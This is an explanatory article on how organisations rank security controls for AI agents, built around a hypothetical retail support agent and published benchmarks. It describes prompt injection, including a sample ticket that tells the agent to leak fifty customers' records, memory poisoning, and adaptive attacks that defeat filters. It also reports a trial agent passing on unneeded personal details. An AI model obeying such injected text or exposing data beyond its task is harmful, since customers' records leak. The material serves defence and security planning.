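# How organisations rank security controls for AI agents by efficacy, practicality and return on investment

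## What security controls for AI agents are and why they have to be ranked

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, such as a database query or an email function. A control is any measure that lowers the likelihood of a harmful event or the damage it does. Controls for agents range from a single permission setting to monitoring systems that take a team months to build, and public catalogues list dozens of them. An organisation that deploys an agent can rarely afford or staff them all at once, so it has to rank them. The ranking depends on efficacy (how far a control reduces expected harm in that deployment), practicality (whether the organisation has the skills, tools, time and authority to apply and maintain it) and return on investment (how the loss it avoids compares with what it costs).

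### Agents, chatbots and conventional software

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) uses a working definition: a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for its user. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced models. Tools distinguish an agent from a chatbot, which produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. If a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she is due a refund, no money moves until an employee acts on the mistake, but an agent with access to the payment system can issue the refund itself.

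Conventional software also queries databases and moves money, but a programmer sets its steps in advance and a tester can check them. In an agent, the model picks each step based on its input text, so rewording a request can change what the agent does. Some of that text may come from strangers. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a discussion paper by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) and the research organisation FAR.AI, concludes that conventional security controls are still necessary for agents but not sufficient.

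A hypothetical retailer runs a customer-support agent that reads tickets from the public, looks up any of 500,000 customer records, sends replies and issues refunds. A human support clerk has much the same powers, but would probably balk at a ticket that asked for other people's addresses.

### Disclosure and unwanted actions

Two security harms matter most for such a system. One is disclosure of sensitive data, as when a reply to one customer contains another customer's address and order history. The other is an unwanted action, such as issuing a refund that the customer wasn't owed. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) likewise notes in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that agents may have access to sensitive data and can change their surroundings, for example by updating a customer database or making a payment.

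The retailer can sometimes recover the money from a wrongful refund, and it knows exactly how much each one cost. But it cannot recall an address that a stranger has already read, and the size of a leak depends mostly on how many records the agent could reach.

Either harm can occur without an attacker. The retailer's agent might confuse two customers with the same surname, or misread the returns policy and apply its misreading to every ticket that week. The Frontier Model Forum lists badly aligned instructions, errors that compound over many steps, and deliberate attacks as causes of harmful actions.

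The attack that most concerns agent builders is prompt injection, in which text placed in an agent's input makes it follow someone else's instructions. It works because the system does not clearly separate the instructions it should trust from the data it should only process. In a direct injection, the user types the malicious text, while in an indirect one the attacker puts it somewhere the agent will look, such as a document or web page. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email from an unknown sender containing hidden instructions that lead the recipient's email agent to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker.

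The retailer's version would be a ticket about a late parcel with an extra paragraph at the bottom instructing the agent to look up fifty other customers and paste their details into its reply. The attacker needs no stolen password because the agent already has permission for every step. A system that checks only whether the agent may read a record and send a reply would therefore allow the attack. If the agent keeps a memory between tasks, a false claim or standing instruction planted there can also shape its behaviour long after the original message has gone.

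### How a control changes a risk

A risk is made up of likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance that a harmful event happens in a given period, or the number of times it happens. Impact is the damage each time. For the invented retailer, a data leak has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cost $2,000,000, while wrongful refunds happen 20 times a year and cost $1,500 each. A leak would cost more than 1,300 times as much as a wrongful refund but is much rarer. A real retailer would have to estimate these figures, and would probably know those for refunds far better than those for leaks.

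Controls act on one part of the risk or the other, and sometimes both. The Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) Framework, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), has examples of each type. The company LatticeFlow reproduces the framework's entries in an online catalogue, *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (2025).

One control that prevents harm is denying an agent access to personal or sensitive data unless its task strictly requires it. GovTech wants organisations to enforce this at the data layer, so that the database rejects a disallowed query whatever led the agent to make it. If the retailer's agent cannot read dates of birth, no ticket can cause it to reveal them.

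For detection, GovTech recommends logging every tool call, with the tool's name, the inputs, the caller, the time and the result. A log doesn't stop anything by itself, but if somebody reads it, the retailer can notice a problem after the third suspicious refund. GovTech lists regular log review as a separate control.

Thresholds on the agent's activity limit harm. One of GovTech's examples caps an agent at 50 calls to other software per task. If the retailer allowed three record lookups per ticket, a hijacked agent could expose three customers' records before the cap stopped it. An attacker could submit more tickets, so a per-ticket cap works better with a daily cap.

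These types overlap. A ceiling on refund amounts prevents large wrongful refunds and also limits what an attacker gains from small ones. Controls also differ in mechanism. Rule-based controls apply fixed logic outside the model, while model-based controls rely on a model, such as a classifier that flags suspicious text.

Whatever mix of controls an organisation applies, some risk remains, which is called residual risk. GovTech's *For AI Developers*, a guide to using the framework, describes a team building a fact-checking agent that searches the web. Even with filters on incoming text, the team counted sophisticated prompt injection as a residual risk because attack techniques keep changing, and it planned to monitor the system's calls and outputs for anomalies. It also expected the agent to struggle to tell good sources from bad ones in specialised subjects, so it chose to begin with small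 pilots in which experts checked the answers. Whether a residual risk is acceptable depends on the organisation's risk appetite, which is how much risk it is willing to accept in exchange for what the agent does.

### Why an organisation cannot simply apply everything

GovTech's *Interactive Risk Register* contains 46 risks and 88 controls. LatticeFlow gives 108 controls for the same framework because it counts a control again under each risk that the control addresses. Human approval before high-impact actions, for instance, appears under five risks. The figure of 88 also slightly overstates the number of distinct controls. A limit on simultaneous queries to external systems appears twice under different numbers, and at least five entries require a person to approve or confirm some class of action. Merging these overlapping entries would still leave dozens of controls. The governance framework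 that MDDI launched also has a long list, with 94 controls for 18 risks by LatticeFlow's count, which may also include repeats.

An organisation can drop many entries that do not apply to its own agent. The retailer's agent writes no code and works alone, so it does not need the controls on generated code or the rules for messages between agents. The controls that remain still have to be ranked. In GovTech's fact-checking example, the team scored 35 risks for impact and likelihood and kept the six that scored above a cut-off. Those six still called for 13 different controls, and the scores could not rank them because they measured the risks, not each control's effect on those risks.

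The remaining controls need time from the same people. Staff have to read the logs and approve the refunds, and a classifier needs new tests when the model or the attacks change. In a mid-sized retailer, the engineer who could narrow the agent's database access may well be the one who would build the logging. The order of the work also matters because the agent is usually running in the meantime. If a control that would stop most leaks waits six months behind one that stops very few, the retailer carries the larger risk for those six months.

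More money would ease this, but organisations would still have to choose, because controls also make agents less useful. The Frontier Model Forum notes that tighter limits on an agent's scope can make it less usable, and that users may click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. MDDI also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has worked well in the past. If the retailer's staff had to approve every reply, the agent would only draft replies, and after a few hundred harmless drafts the approvals might provide little protection.

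Working through a catalogue from top to bottom is also a way of ranking controls, but a poor one. GovTech's first control, choosing a trustworthy model developer, is sensible, but the rule against unnecessary access to personal data, which bears directly on the retailer's $2,000,000 leak, is number 82 of 88.

### CSA's four steps

CSA offers a procedure for deciding what to do. It appears in *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to the agency's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems, which CSA released in June 2026 after a public consultation. The procedure has four steps:

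1. Assess the risks to the system.
2. Prioritise what to address, according to likelihood, impact, available resources and risk appetite.
3. Choose and apply the relevant controls.
4. Evaluate the residual risk, and either accept it or reduce it further.

CSA suggests that the risk assessment for an agent include a map of its workflow, showing where an attacker could exploit a weakness. The retailer's map would show a ticket coming in, the agent looking up a record and possibly issuing a refund, and a reply going out. An outsider controls the text of the ticket, data can leave in the reply, and money can leave in the refund. The retailer could draw this map in an afternoon, and it would suggest possible controls on the ticket text, the lookup, the refund and the reply.

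Prioritising is harder, and CSA gives it only a short paragraph. The four considerations are reasonable, but they come in different units. Likelihood is a probability or a frequency, impact is usually money, resources include staff hours and skills, and risk appetite is a judgement by management. CSA does not explain how to weigh them against each other. Two competent teams at the retailer could follow the procedure and reach opposite plans. One might begin with the data leak, because a single event could cost $2,000,000, and the other with refunds, because they are going wrong now and a spending cap takes a day to set up.

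GovTech leaves a similar gap, since each organisation must decide for itself how to rank controls. GovTech's four steps are to identify the agent's capabilities, evaluate the risks, adopt or adapt controls, and assess the remaining risk. It acknowledges that some controls will be infeasible or ineffective in a particular case and asks teams to use their judgement. This is a fair position for a public agency, which cannot know how many records a given retailer holds, what its engineers can build or how much loss it could absorb.

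The retailer's shortlist might include a rule that the agent can open only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, the removal of sensitive fields before the agent sees them, staff approval for refunds, a classifier for suspicious tickets and a log of tool calls. All five are defensible, so to rank them the retailer first needs to estimate how much each would reduce the 10% leak probability or the 20 wrongful refunds.

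## How to measure whether a control works

To measure a control's efficacy, an organisation first needs to estimate the expected harm that the control is supposed to reduce. The expected annual harm is the likelihood of an event over a year multiplied by its impact. For the retailer's data leak, that is 10% of $2,000,000, or $200,000 a year. For wrongful refunds, it is 20 times $1,500, or $30,000 a year.

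Suppose one control halves the probability of a leak and another cuts its cost by a quarter. Together they leave 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the original harm, or $75,000 a year. They therefore reduce harm by 62.5%, not the 75% that adding the two figures would give. In general, if controls lower likelihood by a fraction *a* and impact by a fraction *b*, their combined efficacy is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

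Likelihood and impact need different evidence. The retailer can work out much of the impact from its own systems, since it knows how many records the agent can reach and how large a refund it can issue. Likelihood is harder to estimate because it depends on both how often people attack, which no test can reveal, and how often an attack works, which the retailer can test. Most published research on agent security measures how often attacks work.

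### Attack success, false alarms and lost usefulness

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that reach their goal. If 100 test tickets carry hidden instructions and the agent leaks data in response to five of them, the attack success rate is 5% and the block rate is 95%.

A benchmark makes such counts repeatable. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces: an office suite, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks for the agent, such as paying a bill, and a set of goals for the attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each security test pairs a task with a goal, which gave 629 tests in the first version. The software plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, then runs the agent. A short program then inspects the simulated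 bank or mailbox to see whether the money moved or the message went out. The benchmark uses fixed checks instead of a model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark also gives the agent each malicious goal as an ordinary request. If the agent can't complete the goal even then, a failed attack is weak evidence of security, because the agent may just lack the ability to carry it out.

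AgentDojo reports two figures alongside the attack success rate. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of security tests in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful. These figures are needed because a control could reduce attack success to zero by switching the agent off. In the 2024 tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a classifier that scanned every tool output brought attack success down to about 8%. But it aborted the task whenever it flagged something, and it flagged so much harmless text that the agent became significantly less useful.

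The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a control flags, and even a low rate can create a lot of work. Suppose the retailer receives 2,000 tickets a day, two of them attacks, and its classifier flags 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless tickets. It will flag about two attacks and 20 harmless tickets a day. Staff will have to review about ten false alarms for each real attack, and they may well start approving flagged tickets without checking them carefully.

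### What a 95% block rate means when an attacker can retry

Suppose a control blocks 95% of the harmful events that reach it. If those events are the agent's own random errors, harm falls by 95%, because the errors don't become more frequent in response to the control. The retailer's 20 wrongful refunds a year fall to one on average, and their yearly cost falls from $30,000 to $1,500.

An attacker who wants customer records can keep trying until something works. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. After 60 attempts it is about 95%. The average number of successes in 20 attempts is one, as with the refunds, but one success may expose thousands of records.

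The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, where *s* is the success rate per attempt. Against an attacker who makes 200 attempts, a fivefold cut in *s*, from 5% to 1%, lowers the chance of a breach only from nearly 100% to 87%. Reducing *n* can help more. If the retailer suspends an account after three suspicious tickets, an attacker with a 5% chance per ticket has a 14% chance of success before having to open another account.

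Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a guide. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card (the developer's published account of its tests) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one breach would have reached 98% by the 20th attempt. The measured rate was only 78.6% by the 200th, probably because every attempt failed in some test scenarios while early attempts succeeded in others. Safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%, preventing about a quarter of the breaches a persistent attacker would otherwise have achieved. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without safeguards.

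For deliberate attacks, then, the retailer needs the success rate after many attempts. A single-attempt figure is enough for random errors.

### Rule-based and model-based controls

Rule-based controls avoid much of the retry problem. If the database returns only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, the 200th request for somebody else's record fails just as the first did. Rewording the ticket makes no difference, because the access check doesn't depend on its text. A rule can still fail if an engineer configures it wrongly or if an attacker finds a permitted action that does the same damage. Its efficacy depends mainly on coverage, the share of expected harm that comes from actions it forbids.

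Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026), advises organisations to consider fixed system-level safeguards rather than prompt instructions, especially for higher-risk actions. An organisation that does not want its agent to use a tool should block the tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. If the agent has to follow a set procedure, the developers should build the sequence into the workflow. IMDA favours system-level rules partly because an organisation can define them once and enforce them everywhere, while different users tend to write prompt instructions differently.

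AgentDojo tests a simple control called a tool filter. The model picks the tools a task requires before the agent reads any untrusted data, so an attacker's text can't influence the choice. The agent then loses access to all other tools. An agent summarising emails, for example, can read them but can't send any. Against GPT-4o, the filter reduced the success rate of the benchmark's main attack from almost half of cases to 7.5%.

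The filter cannot stop an attack that uses only the tools the agent needs for its task, and such an attack was possible in 17% of the tests. The retailer's agent is also exposed, because it must look up records and send replies to answer tickets, and an attacker can steal addresses with those same tools. The retailer therefore also needs a rule on how the agent uses each tool, such as which customer's record it may open.

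CaMeL, a 2025 design by several researchers including AgentDojo's lead author, separates an agent's control flow (which steps it takes, and in what order) from untrusted data. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a small program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as a date or an address from untrusted documents. The surrounding software tracks where each value came from and checks it against fixed policies before running a tool. Malicious text in a document therefore cannot add a step to the plan, but the design makes the agent somewhat less flexible and takes a good deal of engineering.

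This kind of separation does not protect the content of the data. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues gave the example that text in a hotel listing could make an agent recommend that hotel without changing any of the agent's steps. The retailer would also have to adapt CaMeL, because a ticket is both the customer's request and text from a stranger. Its engineers would have to define the permitted plan themselves: find the ticket's author, open that person's order and draft a reply.

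Model-based controls are useful too, because nobody can write a rule for every case. A refund ceiling stops a $5,000 refund, but not six $80 refunds requested in differently worded tickets that all tell the same invented story about a broken lamp. A classifier might recognise the repeated story. IMDA says model-based safeguards can be the most effective kind where a risk is hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content, which takes many forms. They are also quick to add, since a classifier can sit in front of an existing agent without changes to the agent or its database.

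For the retailer, this suggests setting fixed limits on record access and refund amounts, and using a classifier to detect attacks within those limits. If the classifier misses an attack, the limits still cap the damage.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

Developers of model-based defences often publish attack success rates close to zero. They usually measure these rates by replaying a fixed collection of known attacks, or by running a generic automated attack with a small budget. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, studies the defence and changes the attack to get past it.

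Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences in this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The defences covered prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. The team used automated attacks that proposed candidate texts, scored the results and used the scores to produce better candidates. It also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

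Two of the defences work through the prompt. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Attack success rates against these defences were as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks but exceeded 95% with the adaptive search. For a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

Input filters did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers designed to detect injections, and the search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business messages, so lowering a filter's threshold enough to catch them would also flag a lot of harmless text. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25% if their errors were unrelated, but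 an attacker looks for text that gets past both.

These tests favoured the attacker, because the automated search saw each filter's verdict and confidence score, which the retailer would never show to a customer. The researchers also did not try to measure how much effort a break requires. The results therefore do not mean that 90% of real attacks would get through. But hiding the filters' output offers little protection, since human attackers succeeded in every case the study examined, even with limited information and feedback. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke all of them.

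Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. For the retailer, a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test set is reasonable evidence that a filter will stop copied attacks from casual troublemakers, but very weak evidence that it will stop someone determined to steal the customer database. All 12 defences depended on how a model behaves, and none simply restricted what the agent could reach, so the study gives no reason to doubt a database permission.

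### Injection resistance in 2026

The underlying model's resistance to attack also matters, because it determines how many attacks succeed before the organisation adds any control. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. In the competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

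Seventeen-fold differences of this kind are useful. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 10% chance of succeeding at least once against the most resistant model and an 83% chance against the least resistant. With 200 attempts, the chance against the most resistant model would rise to 63%. Participants also kept finding attacks that worked, and successes against each model grew roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition.

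The rates could be too high for a particular deployment, because participants saw the conversation before their text and knew exactly which action to trigger, and a real attacker would rarely know so much. They could also be too low, because the counts include beginners' failed experiments and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result to that date on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures from August. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat and 3.77% of indirect attacks hidden in content that an agent processes.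 An organisation that saw only the chat figure would underestimate its agent's exposure to indirect attacks by a factor of about 75.

Buying a newer or larger model does not reliably reduce the risk of compromise by indirect injection. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark of these attacks, found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs across models ended in compromise. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano.

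A model's rank can also depend on where the malicious text enters. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through AgentDojo's tasks twice, once with the attacker's text in a tool's output and once with the same text in the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool does. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 swapped places between the two runs. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool output and 74.6% through the description, while for GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%.

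Differences this large were unusual. For the median model, testing only the tool output understated the worse of the two risks by 1.4 percentage points. Prompt-based defences, however, left much more exposure through tool descriptions than through tool output, where they cut attacks substantially. A tool filter that took account of the descriptions suppressed both kinds of attack. An organisation that installs tools from outside suppliers should therefore test the descriptions too.

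### Why published figures do not produce a ranking

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that controls cannot be ranked by their published success rates. The 86 papers on threats used 124 different benchmarks or datasets, and 93 of those appeared in only one paper. Because published results lack a common benchmark or metric, ranking two injection defences requires running both again.

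Studies define the attack success rate differently. Some count an attack as successful when the agent starts to follow the malicious instruction, others only when it finishes. Shahriar and colleagues note that on one benchmark for web agents, the rate was as high as 85.7% by the looser definition and 16.7% by the stricter one. The rate also depends on which attempts are counted. In the Gray Swan competition, the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging.

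Measured attack success rates also depend on the judge, the task and whether the runs finish. The *INFUSE* average of 19.6% comes from a language model judge, while a simpler automatic check on the same benchmark gave 15.4%. *INFUSE* also reports a success rate of only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but warns against reading this as robustness because a spending cap cut the runs short. In the original AgentDojo tests, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack workspace, where outsiders controlled much of what the agent read, while no attack succeeded on one travel task.

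Costs are even harder to compare. Of the 92 defence papers in the survey, only 18 reported security, usefulness, computing cost and delay together, and 36 discussed cost only in general terms. According to the survey, its table of defences should not be used as a ranking, because each system solved a different problem on different hardware.

If published results show that adaptive attackers have broken a filter, the retailer should not rely on it alone to protect 500,000 records, whatever figure the vendor reports. But to choose between the two filters it is considering, the retailer has to test both on its own agent.

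### What an organisation should test itself

The basic test is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the control. The retailer could copy its system, fill the copy with invented customers and run it on past tickets with the personal details replaced. It would then record how many tickets the agent resolves, how many harmless ones the control blocks and how many attacks end with another customer's data leaving the system. The attacks should cover each place where a stranger's words reach the agent, including attachments and the delivery notes on an order. Someone who knows exactly how each control works should also spend a few days trying to defeat it.

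IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow, including whether the agent calls the right tools with the right permissions and asks for human approval when it should. It also advises repeating the tests, because an agent can respond differently to the same input. Even if 100 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 20 independent attempts has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. The retailer would need about 600 straight failures to support a claim that the success rate is no higher than 0.5%.

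Access rules need a more systematic check, because a gap may affect only one type of user. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, was worried about leaks from an internal agent that answers business questions. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested the agent with seven user accounts across four areas of the business to see whether each user could get only the data they were allowed to see. The retailer could do the same with a few dozen invented customers, including two with the same surname.

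Some tests should involve no attacker. In a trial that Google ran with Singapore government agencies, an agent helped citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need. The testers had logged its reasoning, so they could see that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on all the information it had.

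Human approval and logging need different measures from filters. To test approval, the retailer can add some invalid refunds to the queue and count how many the staff reject. To test logging, it can stage an incident and time how long staff take to notice. If the agent can leak 100 records an hour, finding the problem in two hours instead of two days reduces the loss from 4,800 records to 200.

The retailer then has to estimate expected harm from its test results, which involves some guesswork. Suppose it puts the yearly probability of a leak at 10%, and attributes seven of those percentage points to injection and three to the agent's own mistakes. A ticket classifier reduces only the injection risk. If the tests suggest that it would stop half of all determined attackers, the yearly probability falls to 6.5%, an efficacy of 35%. Given the record of such classifiers, a range is better than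 a single figure. If the classifier stops between a fifth and four-fifths of attackers, its efficacy is between 14% and 56%. A rule that limits the agent to the ticket author's record affects both sources of risk. The main uncertainty is whether the rule has gaps, which the retailer can check for one account at a time.

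## Whether an organisation can put a control into place

A control that does well in a test reduces harm only if somebody can install it in the live system and keep it working. For example, the retailer's rule that the agent may open only the ticket author's record has no effect until an engineer implements it. A manager can't easily check a team's claim that a control is "easy" or "hard", so it helps to ask six narrower questions whose answers the manager can verify.

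### Six questions and a scale

The retailer can score each answer from 1 to 5, where the two ends have these meanings:

| Question | A score of 1 means | A score of 5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the skill? | Nobody on the staff, and no contractor in view | A named employee who has done it before |
| Does a mature tool exist? | The team would have to invent one | The system already has the feature |
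| How long does deployment take? | More than a year | Less than a week |
| Who has authority over the system? | An outside company with no duty to change it | The team that wants the control |
| Who maintains the control? | Nobody | A named person with time set aside |
| How much does it hinder users? | They cannot do their jobs without going around it | They do not notice it |

The overall score should be the lowest of the six, because one missing condition can block a control. If the retailer had everything it needed except authority over the system, the average would still be high, at 4.3, even though it could not install the control. The manager can also use the lowest score to see what to fix first.

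These scores only rank controls, so a 4 is not twice as practical as a 2. The same control may score a 2 at the retailer and a 5 at a bank with a large security department.

### Three controls at the retailer

Suppose the retailer has three engineers and one security analyst, none of whom has built a machine-learning system. They might score three possible controls as follows:

| Question | Permission change | Custom injection classifier | Cryptographic agent identity |
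|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Tool | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Time | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Authority | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Effect on users | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Overall (lowest)** | **4** | **2** | **1** |

The permission change would limit the agent to the ticket author's record. Many databases can already filter records by user, so an engineer could write the rule in a day and test it in a week or two. The ordinary software around the agent, not the model, would have to send the customer's verified account number to the database with each query, because an attacker's text could change a number supplied by the model. Some users would notice the rule. For example, a customer asking about a gift that her brother ordered would have to wait for a human clerk.

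To build a custom classifier, the four-person team would have to collect past tickets, assemble examples of attacks, train a model and choose a threshold. That might take several months, and somebody would then have to retest the classifier as attacks changed. At the false alarm rate assumed earlier, staff would also have to clear about 20 harmless tickets a day. Using a ready-made filter instead would probably raise the overall score to 3, although the retailer would still have to test it on its own tickets.

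With cryptographic identity, the agent's software holds a secret key and signs each request, so the receiving system can verify which agent sent it and on whose authority. The retailer could set this up for its own database fairly quickly. The low scores are for a version that also covers the payment provider and the courier, which would have to check the signatures and interpret the permissions in the same way. Each company decides whether and when to do that work.

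### The shortage of skills

Many organisations will score lowest on skill. In July and August 2025, the professional association ISC2 ran an online survey of 16,029 people responsible for security at their workplaces, reported in *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). Of the respondents, 59% reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% a year earlier. AI was the skill they named most often, at 41%. Misconfigured systems, which 24% named as a consequence, are a particular worry for access rules.

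The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 46% of small organisations and 29% of large ones named a shortage of security skills when asked for their "greatest challenge to becoming cyber resilient". Its survey ran from late August to 1 October 2025 and had 804 qualified participants, including executives and public-sector security leaders. Respondents could give up to three answers, so some may have left out a skills shortage, and the true shares could be higher.

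The World Economic Forum also asked whether an organisation's workforce has "the skills needed to achieve its current cybersecurity objectives". Among organisations that reported insufficient resilience, 85% lacked critical people and skills, compared with 22% of highly resilient organisations. The three scarcest roles included identity and access management specialists, whom an organisation would want to manage agents' permissions and identities.

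SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports similar results from about 1,000 respondents. Sixty percent of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills, and 27% reported breaches tied directly to such gaps. SANS sells security training and ISC2 sells certifications, so both benefit when employers worry about skills. The World Economic Forum has less of a stake, and its figures also suggest that organisations lack skills.

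These surveys mostly cover security in general, and there is less evidence about agents in particular. According to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026), 28.5% of security job advertisements in the G7 countries now ask for AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier. In a Cisco survey cited in the same article, employers struggled most to find junior candidates with hands-on experience of AI agents (49%). The retailer therefore can't count on hiring a graduate on a low salary to build its classifier.

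An organisation that lacks the skills for a control can hire outside help. In the ISC2 survey, 20% said their organisations outsourced work to make up for missing skills and 17% said they hired temporary contractors. A contractor can raise the skill score within weeks, but the maintenance score stays low if the contractor leaves and nobody else understands the system.

The skills a control requires also depend on how ambitiously an organisation interprets it. CSA's workflow map needs only a whiteboard, but the agency's draft addendum also described taint tracing, which means following untrusted data as it moves through the system. In its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG) asked how companies could identify these flows without building entirely new, resource-intensive systems. At the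 retailer, the hand-drawn map would score 5, while software that automatically labels every value might score 1.

### Why agent identity is still immature

Most access systems were designed for people and for programs with fixed jobs. IMDA identifies several places where agents do not fit.

One difficulty is that credentials usually have a static scope. A scope is the list of actions a credential allows, such as reading orders and issuing refunds, and in current systems an administrator usually sets it in advance. The retailer's agent can therefore issue refunds even when it is only answering a question about delivery times. Ideally, it would have that permission only while handling a valid refund request. The access system would need reliable information about the task to do this, but an attacker may have written part of the ticket that describes it.

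Current systems also tend to tie each login to one person. An agent may serve hundreds of people with different permissions, so a log entry with only the name "support agent" does not show whose request led to a refund.

Recursive delegation, in which an agent starts sub-agents that may start others, makes this harder. Suppose the retailer replaced its single agent with a coordinator that passed refund tickets to a refund agent, which asked a third agent to check the courier's records. The courier would receive a request from a program two steps removed from the customer. To judge the request, the courier would need to know who authorised the first step and whether any agent along the way had gained powers that the original user lacked.

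Companies are working on these problems. IMDA cites Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud products that extend company identity systems to agents. It also cites the addition of OAuth 2.1, an established authorisation standard, to the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. But a standard for one connection does not determine how authority should pass along a chain of agents in several companies.

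Cryptographic credentials can already work for a narrow job. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells privacy infrastructure, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits. This is a favourable case because the company already had the expertise and can predict a payroll run almost completely, whereas the retailer can't predict what tickets will arrive tomorrow.

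In the meantime, IMDA recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, linking it to a responsible person or department, and recording all agents and their permissions in a central register. A user should not be able to give an agent more authority than the user has. The retailer can do most of this now. It has one agent, so the register needs only one entry, and replacing a shared employee login with a separate account might take a day. That would not solve delegation, but the retailer's agent has no other agents to delegate to.

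### When a vendor runs the agent

The scores so far assume that the retailer runs its own agent. If it instead subscribed to an agent hosted on a vendor's servers, its authority score would fall sharply, because the vendor would choose the model, write the underlying instructions and decide which filters to apply. The vendor might also change the model without telling the retailer.

IMDA notes that customers may also struggle to find out what information a third-party agent relies on, what it infers from conversations and how the vendor stores the data. This is a familiar problem with suppliers. In the World Economic Forum survey, the top supply-chain risk was being unable to assure the integrity of outside software, hardware and services.

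Vendors and customers usually divide the security work, which is called shared responsibility. The vendor protects its servers and the agent's internal workings, while the customer decides which accounts to connect and who may use the service. But the customer remains accountable for the result. If a retailer's agent leaks a shopper's address, the shopper will complain to the retailer, even if a vendor ran the model.

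The customer's first opportunity to put controls into place is the contract, which can require the vendor to report incidents, restrict the use of customer data and give notice of major changes. IMDA also suggests asking for technical features such as narrowly scoped access keys and logs of tool calls. A contract can't block an attack. A mid-sized retailer may also have to accept the vendor's standard terms, though it has far more leverage before it signs than after a leak.

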